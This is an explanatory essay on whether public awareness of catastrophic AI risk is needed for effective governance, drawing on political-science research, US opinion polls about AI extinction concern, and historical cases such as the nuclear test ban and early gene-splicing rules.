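# Whether public awareness of AI risk is needed to solve it, and how that risk has shaped politics

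## What it means to say the public must understand AI risk

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. For years, mostly specialists argued about it. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Later that year, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) interprets these events as a sign that fear of losing control now drives state policy,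 but acknowledges that more concern among researchers and the public may not change what governments do.

Some philosophers reject the premise that AI poses a serious danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contends that political interest in AI extinction has gone further than the arguments for it justify. People who accept the premise disagree about whether ordinary citizens must understand the danger before governments will act well. Some favour a public route through voters, mass media, protest and elections. Others favour an insider route through experts, officials and companies, which attracts little attention.

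"The public must understand" can mean several things. Awareness is knowing that people seriously claim such a risk exists, even if one thinks the claim is nonsense. The best test of awareness is whether someone names the risk unprompted. Concern is saying, when asked, that one is worried about it. Salience is how high the issue ranks among the things that decide a vote or take up a politician's time. The blog post *Quiet politics* (2011) quotes the political scientist Pepper Culpepper's definition of salience as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues". Mobilisation is acting on a concern by voting, writing to a representative, donating or protesting.

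Public concern about AI risk doesn't always reflect understanding, affect votes or influence policy. Someone who has never connected AI with extinction may still tell a pollster that it worries them, because the question supplied the idea. Someone else may know the arguments well and worry a lot about them, but vote based on the cost of rent. Even people who tell their government what they think may have no influence. *Lost in Translation* (2025), which compares public consultations on AI in the United States, Colombia and Australia, concludes in its subtitle that policymakers "are not really listening".

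### What would refute the claim

If broad public awareness is strictly necessary, effective governance never happens without it. One clear case of effective and lasting control over a danger that most voters had never heard of would refute this. Cases in which awareness and good rules arrived together cannot prove it, because the rules might have come anyway. If awareness is sufficient, effective governance always follows from it, and one well-informed public without effective rules would refute this. The weaker claim that awareness helps is harder to test, because it means only that awareness makes effective governance more likely, and a single case can neither prove nor refute that.

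A counterexample from another technology disproves only the general claim that governments never control dangerous technologies without public awareness. A defender can still argue that AI is different because the limits would cost more, richer companies would fight them and more countries would have to agree. That is a fair reply, but the defender then has to explain which difference matters, and is now claiming only that very costly rules need public awareness.

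To count as effective governance, a rule must be binding, which the Bletchley Declaration is not, and some authority must enforce it. It must address the catastrophic danger rather than a neighbouring problem such as deepfakes or job losses. It must also survive a change of government, and an order that one president signs alone can be revoked by the next. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) distinguishes three outcomes for a new agency. In maintenance, it carries on with the same task; in termination, the government abolishes it without replacing it; and in succession, another body replaces it and takes on similar problems. Succession can count as survival if the new body keeps the duty as well as the staff. A rule could meet all these conditions and still set its limit in the wrong place, so governance can be effective without solving the problem.

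### Why obscurity favours companies

The best argument that public awareness is necessary starts with what happens to issues the public ignores. Culpepper (2012), in *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, summarized the finding of a book on corporate control in Europe and Japan as "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

Culpepper uses the term "quiet politics" for issues that voters are indifferent to, such as the rules on company takeovers. Politicians tend to leave these issues to committees of experts. Firms appoint many of those experts, and some are managers themselves. Journalists go to the same people for explanations and quotes, and outsiders don't object because they aren't paying attention. Once voters start to care about an issue, parties have a reason to move towards them. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper 2021) argues that people with less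 money can win on issues where they draw press coverage and public concern. Frontier AI fits the pattern of quiet politics uncomfortably well, since many of the people who best understand the most capable models work for the companies that sell them.

Legislators also have little reason to slow a profitable technology if constituents are indifferent and the press is silent. Voting to do so makes enemies at once, and the benefit is a disaster that does not happen. International limits are even harder to secure. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate, and while a president can make lesser agreements alone, a successor can usually drop them.

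Culpepper's argument doesn't quite establish that public awareness is necessary, because it concerns salience, a much more demanding condition than awareness. Culpepper's own examples also show that business can win noisy political fights as well as lose them. Swiss business lost popular votes on executive pay and immigration, but it won one on inheritance tax after arguing that the tax would kill small and medium-sized firms. Danish trade unions benefit from quiet politics, which suggests that it works for anyone with access, including an AI safety researcher who briefs a minister in private. Noisy politics can also turn people against experts as a class, which would hurt the scientists who warn about AI as well as the lobbyists who offer reassurance.

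### The case for leaving it to insiders

The simplest argument against requiring public understanding is speed. A few dozen officials can learn a technical subject in months, but a national electorate may take decades, and frontier AI is advancing too fast to wait that long.

A more contested argument is that average voters have little influence, so informing them is wasted effort. The evidence comes from a 2014 study by the American political scientists Gilens and Page, who analysed 1,779 survey questions about proposed policy changes between 1981 and 2002. They checked whether each change took place within four years. Taken alone, the preferences of people at the median income predicted the outcome well, with a coefficient of 0.64. When the model also included people at the 90th income percentile and organised interest groups, the coefficient for average citizens fell to 0.03, against 0.76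 for the affluent and 0.56 for the groups. Journalists covering the study wrote that America was an oligarchy.

Bashir (2015) found a weakness in the method. The preferences of middle-income and affluent Americans are so closely correlated (0.94 in the raw data, 0.78 after correcting for survey error) that the model has trouble separating the two groups' influence. When Bashir ran it on simulated data in which average citizens' influence had a true coefficient of about 0.4, it estimated essentially no influence in more than a fifth of the trials. Gilens published a reply, and the argument continued. Allen-West describes a 2016 workshop at which Page and Christopher Wlezien drew opposite conclusions from the same data. Wlezien called the result "a coin flip" when the middle and the rich disagree.

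The newest and most damaging reply is Enns (2026), *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*. An earlier and much-cited version of the analysis kept only the policies on which income groups disagreed, and Enns shows that this led to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern in parts of the data disappears or reverses in the whole. Enns concludes that the data cannot separate one income group's influence from another's. When the public was treated as a single group, its opinion predicted policy about as strongly as the positions of business groups did. The claim that voters do not matter now looks weak, although none of this tests the influence of billionaires, because the surveys cannot isolate them.

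Two simpler figures from the same data, both in Bashir's paper, are more relevant to AI. When at least 80% of middle-income Americans favoured a change, it happened 47% of the time, so even overwhelming support is far from sufficient. When neither the middle nor the affluent favoured a change, it still happened 23% of the time, so majority support is not necessary either. These figures measure support rather than awareness, and pollsters presumably ask little about subjects nobody has heard of, so the data would leave out the issues on which quiet politics should work best.

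Public attention also fades. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in an article that *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces at length. At first only experts and interest groups are alarmed about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, who are also confident that society can fix the problem soon. People gradually realise that a real solution would be expensive and would take something away from those who benefit from the present arrangement. Interest declines as they get discouraged, threatened or bored. After that the issue gets little attention, apart from occasional revivals. A campaign that spends years raising awareness may therefore produce only a short period of public pressure, which weakens as people realise what a solution would require.

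But Downs added that agencies and programmes founded during the surge "almost always persist". Peters and Hogwood checked this against 2,071 changes in US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. In the five policy areas where they could compare both sides of a peak, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. They also compared the timing with Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven of twelve areas, and in the following decade in four. Only in social welfare did government move first. Decades are a crude unit, and the order of events does not prove that opinion caused the activity. Still, the pattern favours the view that public attention usually helps, and that it can be brief if somebody uses it to build an institution. (Persistence has limits: Downs's own example,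 the anti-poverty Office of Economic Opportunity, gave way to a successor agency in 1975, which Congress abolished in 1981.)

The last objection is that a frightened public may demand bad rules. Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999) starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut by which people judge an event likely if examples come easily to mind. Social pressure adds to the effect, because people with little information of their own adopt what others seem to believe, and people who privately doubt it keep quiet or play along to protect their reputations. Each repetition makes the belief more available and more plausible to the next person. The result is an availability cascade, a belief that spreads because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. Kuran and Sunstein count the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers used on apples,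 among the costly errors. They want civil servants to be better insulated from mass demands for regulation.

They do not think cascades are always harmful, since campaigns that deliberately start one can overcome "public torpor" about problems that have festered for years. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, point out that the heuristic can push people towards inaction as well as action. Because there has been no AI catastrophe for people to remember, this theory predicts that they will neglect the danger by default, even if it is real, and swing to alarm once something vivid happens.

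Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely noticed event that puts an issue on the political agenda. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is a standard example. Such an event does not produce a law by itself. In John Kingdon's account of policymaking, change comes when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political mood coincide, so insiders who drafted proposals before the public was paying attention often decide what policy results.

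### The argument inside the AI safety field

People who worked on AI safety had most of this debate among themselves. Until about 2022, few of their organisations treated mass outreach as their job. Those who hesitated worried that talk of extinction might sound like science fiction and discredit the subject, or that one political party might adopt the cause and the other automatically oppose it. They also worried that advertising how powerful AI could become might speed up a race to build it, and that the public might panic, despair, or rally behind a measure that sounded safe but did nothing.

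Part of the case for outreach at that time was that most people had no opinion yet, and forming an opinion is easier than reversing one. Advocates also replied that Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already sought publicity for the danger, and that a dozen or more books had so little effect that one clumsy article could hardly do irreversible harm. Some pointed to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, where public fear had brought bans or shutdowns without expert consensus. Advocates see these cases as proof that the public can beat a profitable industry, but readers of Kuran and Sunstein see them as a reason not to involve the public.

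After the 2023 extinction statement, the balance shifted toward public communication. In January 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field, announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. By 2026 much of the argument was about "warning shots", meaning AI disasters short of extinction. Many in the field assumed that governments would do nothing until such a disaster killed people, and some admitted to hoping for one. Opponents answered that AI, unlike most regulated hazards, threatens politicians personally, so leaders who understood the danger would treat it like a possible war. They cited nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before the first detonation. That example shows that leaders can understand a danger without any help from the public, but not that they will then contain it. The United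 States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of warheads while both professing to want disarmament.

Cases can settle more of this than theory can, provided that each one answers the same questions:

1. What did the public know at the time, and was it awareness, concern or real salience?
2. Who pushed for action: scientists, officials, companies, campaigners or voters?
3. What did governments adopt, and did it bind anyone?
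4. Did it last, especially after attention moved on and a new government took office?

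## What polls show about awareness, fear and priority

Nearly all Americans have heard of AI, but most do not connect it with human extinction until someone else mentions it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, found that 76% had heard at least a moderate amount about AI and 5% had heard nothing.

### How many people name AI unprompted

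The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to make extinction risks better known, has tested whether people connect AI with human extinction since December 2022. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* describes the method ("xrisk" is short for existential risk). Participants list, in order of probability, three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. Anyone who names AI, "robots" or "computers" counts as aware, but "technology" doesn't count. The Observatory recruits 300 US adults fluent in English through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

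The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024 and 24% in December 2025. It reached 34% in 2026, after a summer of news about rogue AI.

With 300 people, chance alone could move a result of 34% by about five points either way. The rise from 12% to 15% could therefore be noise. The latest jump of ten points is less likely to be noise, and the rise since 2022 is far too large to be. But these calculations assume a random sample, and people on Prolific volunteered. They probably spend more time online than most Americans and see more news about AI, so the true national figure may be lower. If Prolific's users haven't changed much since 2022, the upward trend is more reliable than the 34% figure. The Observatory also doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself, because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves.

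The test also allows only three answers. Someone who knows the arguments about AI well, but thinks that nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid are all likelier, counts as unaware. Many people do choose other threats. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 1,128 US citizens to choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, 55% chose nuclear war and 34% climate change. The test can also count someone as aware who isn't, since a person who writes "robots" may have seen a film and never heard that any scientist is worried. The test's 34% is therefore a rough guide to how many people think of AI as a leading threat, and more people may know that others see it as one.

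Two thirds of participants still didn't name AI. Otto, who wrote up the 24% result for the Observatory, thought at the time that a majority was still unlikely to support rules aimed specifically at extinction rather than at job losses.

### What people say when a pollster raises the danger

Concern about AI looks far more widespread when the question mentions the danger. Several pollsters asked about it in September 2026, soon after leading figures in the industry had issued public warnings. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports Politico's poll, which the London firm Public First carried out. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) reports a poll the university conducted with its schools of computing and business. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports results from the joint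 polling centre of the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) uses The Economist's regular poll with YouGov. For comparison, the nonprofit Pew Research Center (2026) had asked a more general question in June.

| Poll | Who answered, and when | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
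| Pew Research Center | 3,488 US adults, 22–28 June | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | More concerned 52%, more excited 9%, equally both 37% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | 2,064 US adults online, 13–15 September | How great is the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | "Almost certain" 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| Economist/YouGov, in YouGov | Americans, 18–21 September | How serious are the risks of AI? | "Very serious": Democrats 53%, independents 45%, Republicans 29% |
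| AP-NORC, in Labow | 2,140 US adults, 24–28 September | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at the right pace? | Too quickly 64%, too slowly 8%, about right roughly a quarter |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | US adults, published 30 September | How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a poll by the broadcaster's own survey team, which found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people and want to slow AI development but not stop it. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* found that worry was growing in Britain.

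These figures measure concern, and the poll questions themselves may have prompted some of it. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk, but "moderate" has no agreed meaning, and a respondent might use it for a 2% chance or a 40% one. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten", is doubly hedged. Someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction can still truthfully say they are somewhat concerned about it.

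People may also have a different danger in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Saying that AI is moving "too fast" is vaguer still, because it can refer to jobs. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report on the AP-NORC poll, mentions Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was self-driving trucks. The film *The Terminator* also came up as something that "people relate to".

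Two polls from April 2023 show how much the wording matters. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, or 46% in total. Eleven days later the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 US adults, partly to test whether different questions would give similar results. It estimated that 72% of adults worried little or not at all about AI. Nine per cent thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty.

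Differences between the samples are unlikely to explain such a gap. YouGov's question can prompt people to consider how terrible the end of humanity would be, and almost anyone can be concerned about that possibility. Rethink Priorities asked about everyday worry, and then about likelihood. The same person could consistently answer "somewhat concerned" to YouGov and "not likely" to Rethink Priorities. A journalist could have reported either that almost half of Americans feared extinction from AI or that nearly three quarters were hardly worried.

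Poll results also depend on which answers are offered. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent surveys and found that many people choose a middle option when there is one, which shrinks the positive share in particular. Still, all five surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI. The direction of opinion is therefore much better established than its strength.

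The September warnings don't seem to have turned people against AI in general. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

In polls, frequent AI users are more likely than non-users to worry about AI ending humanity, but less likely to expect it to harm the country. YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Annenberg found that 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, against 54% of non-users. The YouGov result gives weak support to advocates who think that people worry more about extinction as they learn more about AI. The support is weak because people who seek out AI tools differ from those who avoid them in many other ways.

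### Why fear doesn't become a priority

Governments respond to what voters will act on, and few voters rank AI as a top issue. The online magazine *The Argument* polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues (*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). Of all voters polled, 25% thought extinction likely and left AI out of their top two.

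About 2% of voters (27% minus 25%) both expected extinction and treated AI as a top issue, which is roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction. Among the remaining 73% of voters, about one in eighteen ranked AI that high, or 4% of all voters. Rounding makes these ratios rough, but people who believed AI would probably end humanity were barely more likely to rank it as a leading issue. Most of the voters who gave AI priority didn't expect extinction, so they presumably cared about something else, such as jobs.

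Lakshya Jain, the magazine's director of political data, argues that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see effects in their own lives, and that opinion can then change quickly. Jain compares this to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it.

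Annenberg's surveys fit this explanation. Between February–March and June–July 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas, a part of the AI industry they can see, rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same months, the shares of people who expected AI to harm the country and who thought the government had done too little to regulate it did not change significantly.

A voter naming two top issues may choose the cost of living and health care without thinking AI is any less dangerous. Voters may also rank AI low because extinction seems decades away, as it did to many of Rethink Priorities' respondents. Those who do care about AI need a candidate to support, but in the AP-NORC poll, 39% thought neither party could be trusted to do a good job on it, while 23% trusted the Democratic Party more and 21% the Republican Party. Theusch told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything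 I can do to control it".

Some of the 27% may not have meant it. Telling a pollster that humanity is doomed has no consequences for the respondent, and some people may say so to express dislike of AI companies. That would explain why the belief has so little effect on priorities. Either way, a politician who reads that 73% of Americans are worried about human survival has little reason to expect votes for doing something about it. *The Argument* asked before the September warnings, so the 6% may have been out of date by the autumn, but it would have had to grow several times larger to match the level of concern.

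### Liberals and conservatives

For years, AI was unusual among American political issues because liberals and conservatives were similarly worried about it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44%.

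The gap between Democrats and Republicans seems to have opened recently. In October 2025 data, Clearer Thinking, a group that builds tools and runs studies on reasoning, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern. In March 2026 YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without specifying AI, and 46% of Democrats were concerned, compared with 37% of Republicans. By late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly. The difference was smaller in Politico's poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk to humanity, compared with 60% of Donald Trump's voters.

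A likely cause is that people judge AI partly by who is in charge of it. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that in late 2024, with a Democrat in the White House, 56% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, compared with 45% of Republicans. Attitudes have since shifted along party lines. President Trump has dismissed warnings about extinction and opposed a slowdown, which gives Democrats a reason to take the warnings more seriously and Republicans a reason not to. The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because liberals may instead follow news sources that covered the danger more.

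The partisan gap is much narrower on what the government should aim for. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans consider it highly important to keep AI under human control. The parties differ more over whether the government is doing enough. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought it had done too little to regulate AI.

The partisan backlash that people in AI safety feared hasn't happened among voters yet. Conservatives' concern about AI has held steady, and most Republicans still think AI is moving too fast. Concern has risen among liberals, but a fall among conservatives would be a much worse sign for advocates than that rise.

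### Whether concern has fallen

The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that studies public attitudes to AI, reported that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36%. If so, nearly half of the people who used to worry have stopped, and awareness campaigns seem to be failing badly.

YouGov's question about the end of the human race is the best series to compare with this. Concern stood at 46% in April 2023, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% on the same question in a survey of 1,110 adults at the end of 2024. It was 37% in March 2025. So concern fell by about ten points, not thirty, after the burst of attention in 2023. In September 2026 liberals and conservatives were both above that 37%, so national concern has very probably recovered at least in part.

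Other poll series don't show a collapse either. Pew found that the share of people "more concerned than excited" about AI went from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, up from 73% a year earlier. Rutgers found that the share who were angry about AI had grown from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. These questions are about AI in general, but it would be odd for people to grow angrier about AI while losing their fear of it so quickly.

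A change of question could produce a fall as large as Seismic's, from 67% to 36%, without anybody changing their mind. In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but only 33% of the same people picked autonomous agents when they had to choose between agents and human misuse. That gap is larger than Seismic's fall. Seismic's trend would be good evidence only if the Foundation had asked the same kind of sample the same question, with the same answer options, both times. Even then it would be the exception among several series, so it's a poor basis for concluding that the public has stopped worrying.

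### What people choose when offered a policy

Two organisations that favour stricter AI rules have published the most detailed polls on what to do about advanced systems. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute think tank, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, mostly asking them to choose between two policies. Mandatory safety standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. They also beat a ban on systems more powerful than today's, by 66% to 21%. But a temporary ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

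Support for a ban was therefore either 63% or 21%, depending on the alternative. The clearest evidence comes from questions about local data centres, where the Institute kept the wording of the ban identical. The ban was chosen by 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules, but by only 38% when it was data centres with safety requirements. The Institute thinks voters were rejecting the unregulated option more than asking for prohibition, which seems right. It also means that a campaign can get a majority for a ban by not offering the moderate option.

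The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports the group's survey of 2,000 US adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe and controllable. The same share supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it was proven safe, and 73% favoured slow, heavily regulated development. Only 5% wanted development to go as quickly as possible. Participants first read short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI", which makes their answers more informed but less typical of what voters think without such explanations.

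Polls by news organisations and universities found less support for a halt. In Politico's poll, 48% thought AI was already good enough and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47% preferred some form of slowing down.

Polls by different organizations have found majority support for AI regulation in general. Annenberg found that 68% of Americans thought the government had done too little. In a Rutgers poll, 59% wanted strict regulation and 25% wanted minimal regulation. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

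The AI Policy Institute's highest figures need more caution. Eighty-six per cent agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 84% agreed that the risk of losing control is serious and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. People tend to agree with statements that pollsters give them, and the statement about Congress combines two claims. The sample is also weak because it came from online panels that anyone could join. The Institute found that concern about AI rose with age, from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those aged 65 and over. But Annenberg and AP-NORC, whose panels are randomly selected, found the young more worried than the old.

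Opinions about AI are also fairly unstable. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, about four months apart. The correlation between their earlier and later answers (1 would be a perfect match) was 0.64 on AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 on local data centres. Many people had changed their position, even where the national total barely moved.

Preemption, a federal law or order that overrides or blocks state laws, was the least popular proposal in the AI Policy Institute's poll. Half of voters wanted states to be free to regulate AI until Congress acts, and another 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely. Only 16% of voters, and only 20% of Republicans, would bar states from regulating AI.

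## Fallout, gene splicing and the ozone layer

Nuclear fallout, gene splicing and damage to the ozone layer each led governments to restrict a technology after scientists warned of the dangers. Fallout was front-page news around the world. Few people had likely heard of gene splicing when scientists first limited it. Public interest in the ozone layer rose, collapsed and rose again.

### Nuclear fallout

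On 28 February 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), a collection of declassified documents, includes a military analysis of the test. The testers expected a yield of eight megatons and got fifteen, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the fallout made some 5,000 square miles hazardous to human life. It harmed Marshall Islanders more than 100 miles away, and some islands stayed uninhabitable for years, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*. It also fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of the crew died.

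Japanese scientists were soon checking tuna for radiation. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told the magazine Distillations that the Bravo test made people realise contamination could reach them "through our food, our water, and our air". A Japanese petition against the bomb had 20 million signatures by the end of 1955, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment*.

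Scientists could measure fallout even though people couldn't see it. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium in the body and collects in bones and teeth. From late 1958 a committee of scientists and residents in St Louis asked parents to send in their children's baby teeth, and eventually collected about 300,000. The first results, in 1961, showed strontium-90 rising in children born in the early 1950s. The survey didn't prove that the exposure had caused illness, but it gave parents a personal reason to care about weapons tests. Meanwhile the US Atomic Energy Commission publicly denied that testing harmed health, although its own studies had raised questions about strontium-90 in food.

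Protest grew in the United States and Britain. The American magazine editor Norman Cousins helped found the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) in 1957. British marches drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

Americans knew about the tests, but it's less clear that they wanted their government to stop them. Polls compiled by the Coalition to Reduce Nuclear Dangers show that in April 1957, 64% favoured stopping if every other country did. A year later, just after the Soviet Union had announced a halt, 60% told Gallup that the United States should not stop. The answers are compatible, because the second question didn't mention other countries, but they don't amount to a mandate for ending the tests. The issue didn't win Adlai Stevenson the presidency either. He campaigned for a test ban in 1956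 and lost heavily to President Eisenhower.

Eisenhower nevertheless joined a three-power moratorium in October 1958. The documents suggest that foreign opinion strongly influenced his decision. As early as 1954 he had complained that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". In April 1958 the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, warned that the United States could lose allies such as Japan, West Germany and Britain if it refused arms control. According to the History News Network's *The Anniversary the Media--and President Bush--Ignored*, Eisenhower said testing was "not evil" but that "people have been brought to believe that it is". Much of this public pressure came from people who couldn't vote in American elections.

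The moratorium collapsed in 1961, and the two sides tested more than 200 weapons in that year and the next. In October 1962, the Cuban missile crisis brought them close to nuclear war. On 5 August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial (or Limited) Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater.

Diplomatic motives explain the timing of the test ban better than protest does. President Kennedy feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s and wanted above all to stop or isolate China. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, worried about a West German bomb. Burr and Montford show that the United States had proposed a ban that exempted underground tests in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and that Khrushchev rejected the idea until late spring 1963. The public had feared fallout throughout those years, so that fear can't explain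 why Khrushchev, who faced no competitive elections, changed course when he did.

Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives it more credit in *Looking Back*, partly because of Cousins's role in the diplomacy. Pope John XXIII had asked Cousins to visit Khrushchev on Vatican business, and Kennedy used the trip to send a message about a test ban. Cousins went again in April 1963, when talks had stalled over inspections, and persuaded Khrushchev that the quarrel was "an honest misunderstanding". He then suggested the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave at American University in June, which restarted negotiations. Wittner concedes that Cousins had exceptional access but argues that leading a mass movement magnified his influence.

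Public support also made ratification easier. Before the final negotiations began, 73% of Americans cautiously supported the pact (Harris, 1963, *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*). In August, Gallup found 61% in favour of Senate approval and 18% against. These figures suggest that most of the public needed little persuading, although the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* describes Kennedy as persuading "a fearful public". The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, after the military chiefs had obtained conditions on continued testing.

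The treaty was binding, and none of its three original parties has tested in the atmosphere since, though France and China refused to sign and kept doing so for years. Public pressure was probably necessary to get any ban past the American military and weapons laboratories, which opposed one. But the treaty allowed underground tests, which the superpowers carried out routinely, and the arms race continued. Protest then faded, partly because many activists thought the treaty had ended the crisis. The treaty had dealt with the fallout that people could find in their children's teeth, and this reduced the pressure to deal with the rest of the problem. Governments didn't agree on a comprehensive ban until 1996, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999.

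### Gene splicing

Gene splicing, or recombinant DNA, means joining DNA from different organisms and putting it into a cell that copies it. Biologists had only just learned to do this when Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and several colleagues became worried about the possible hazards. They feared, among other things, that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory. In July 1974 they published a letter in *Science* asking for a pause until an international conference could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine. Its *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first voluntary one in the history of science.

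About 150 scientists, joined by some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They agreed to resume most experiments, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Riskier experiments required more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued rules that embodied many of these principles, as Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) recounts. Laboratories that broke the rules could lose federal money, but private companies didn't have to follow them.

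The public had almost no part in starting this. Newspapers covered the moratorium and Asilomar, but most voters can hardly have been familiar with such a new technique, let alone considered it a priority. The scientists who wrote the rules had interests of their own, as one would expect in quiet politics. Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, three months before Asilomar, and Berg knew about the plans to commercialise it.

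Harvard wanted to refit a laboratory for genetic research. On 23 June 1976, the day the NIH published its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held a crowded, televised hearing on whether to ban such work. The announcement of the hearings, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, warned of "a creation that slips beyond control and turns around to destroy the creator". The council imposed a three-month moratorium and then extended it. Early in 1977 it let the research resume under what Cambridge Day describes as the country's first local ordinance on genetic experiments.

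The outcome of the hearing doesn't much support people who fear public panic, though they could cite the hearing itself. The city paused some experiments for a few months, then adopted rules that researchers could accept. A biotechnology boom followed there. Cambridge Day credits the public debate with leading to the boom, which is doubtful, since Harvard and MIT would have attracted companies anyway. But the ordinance clearly didn't drive them away.

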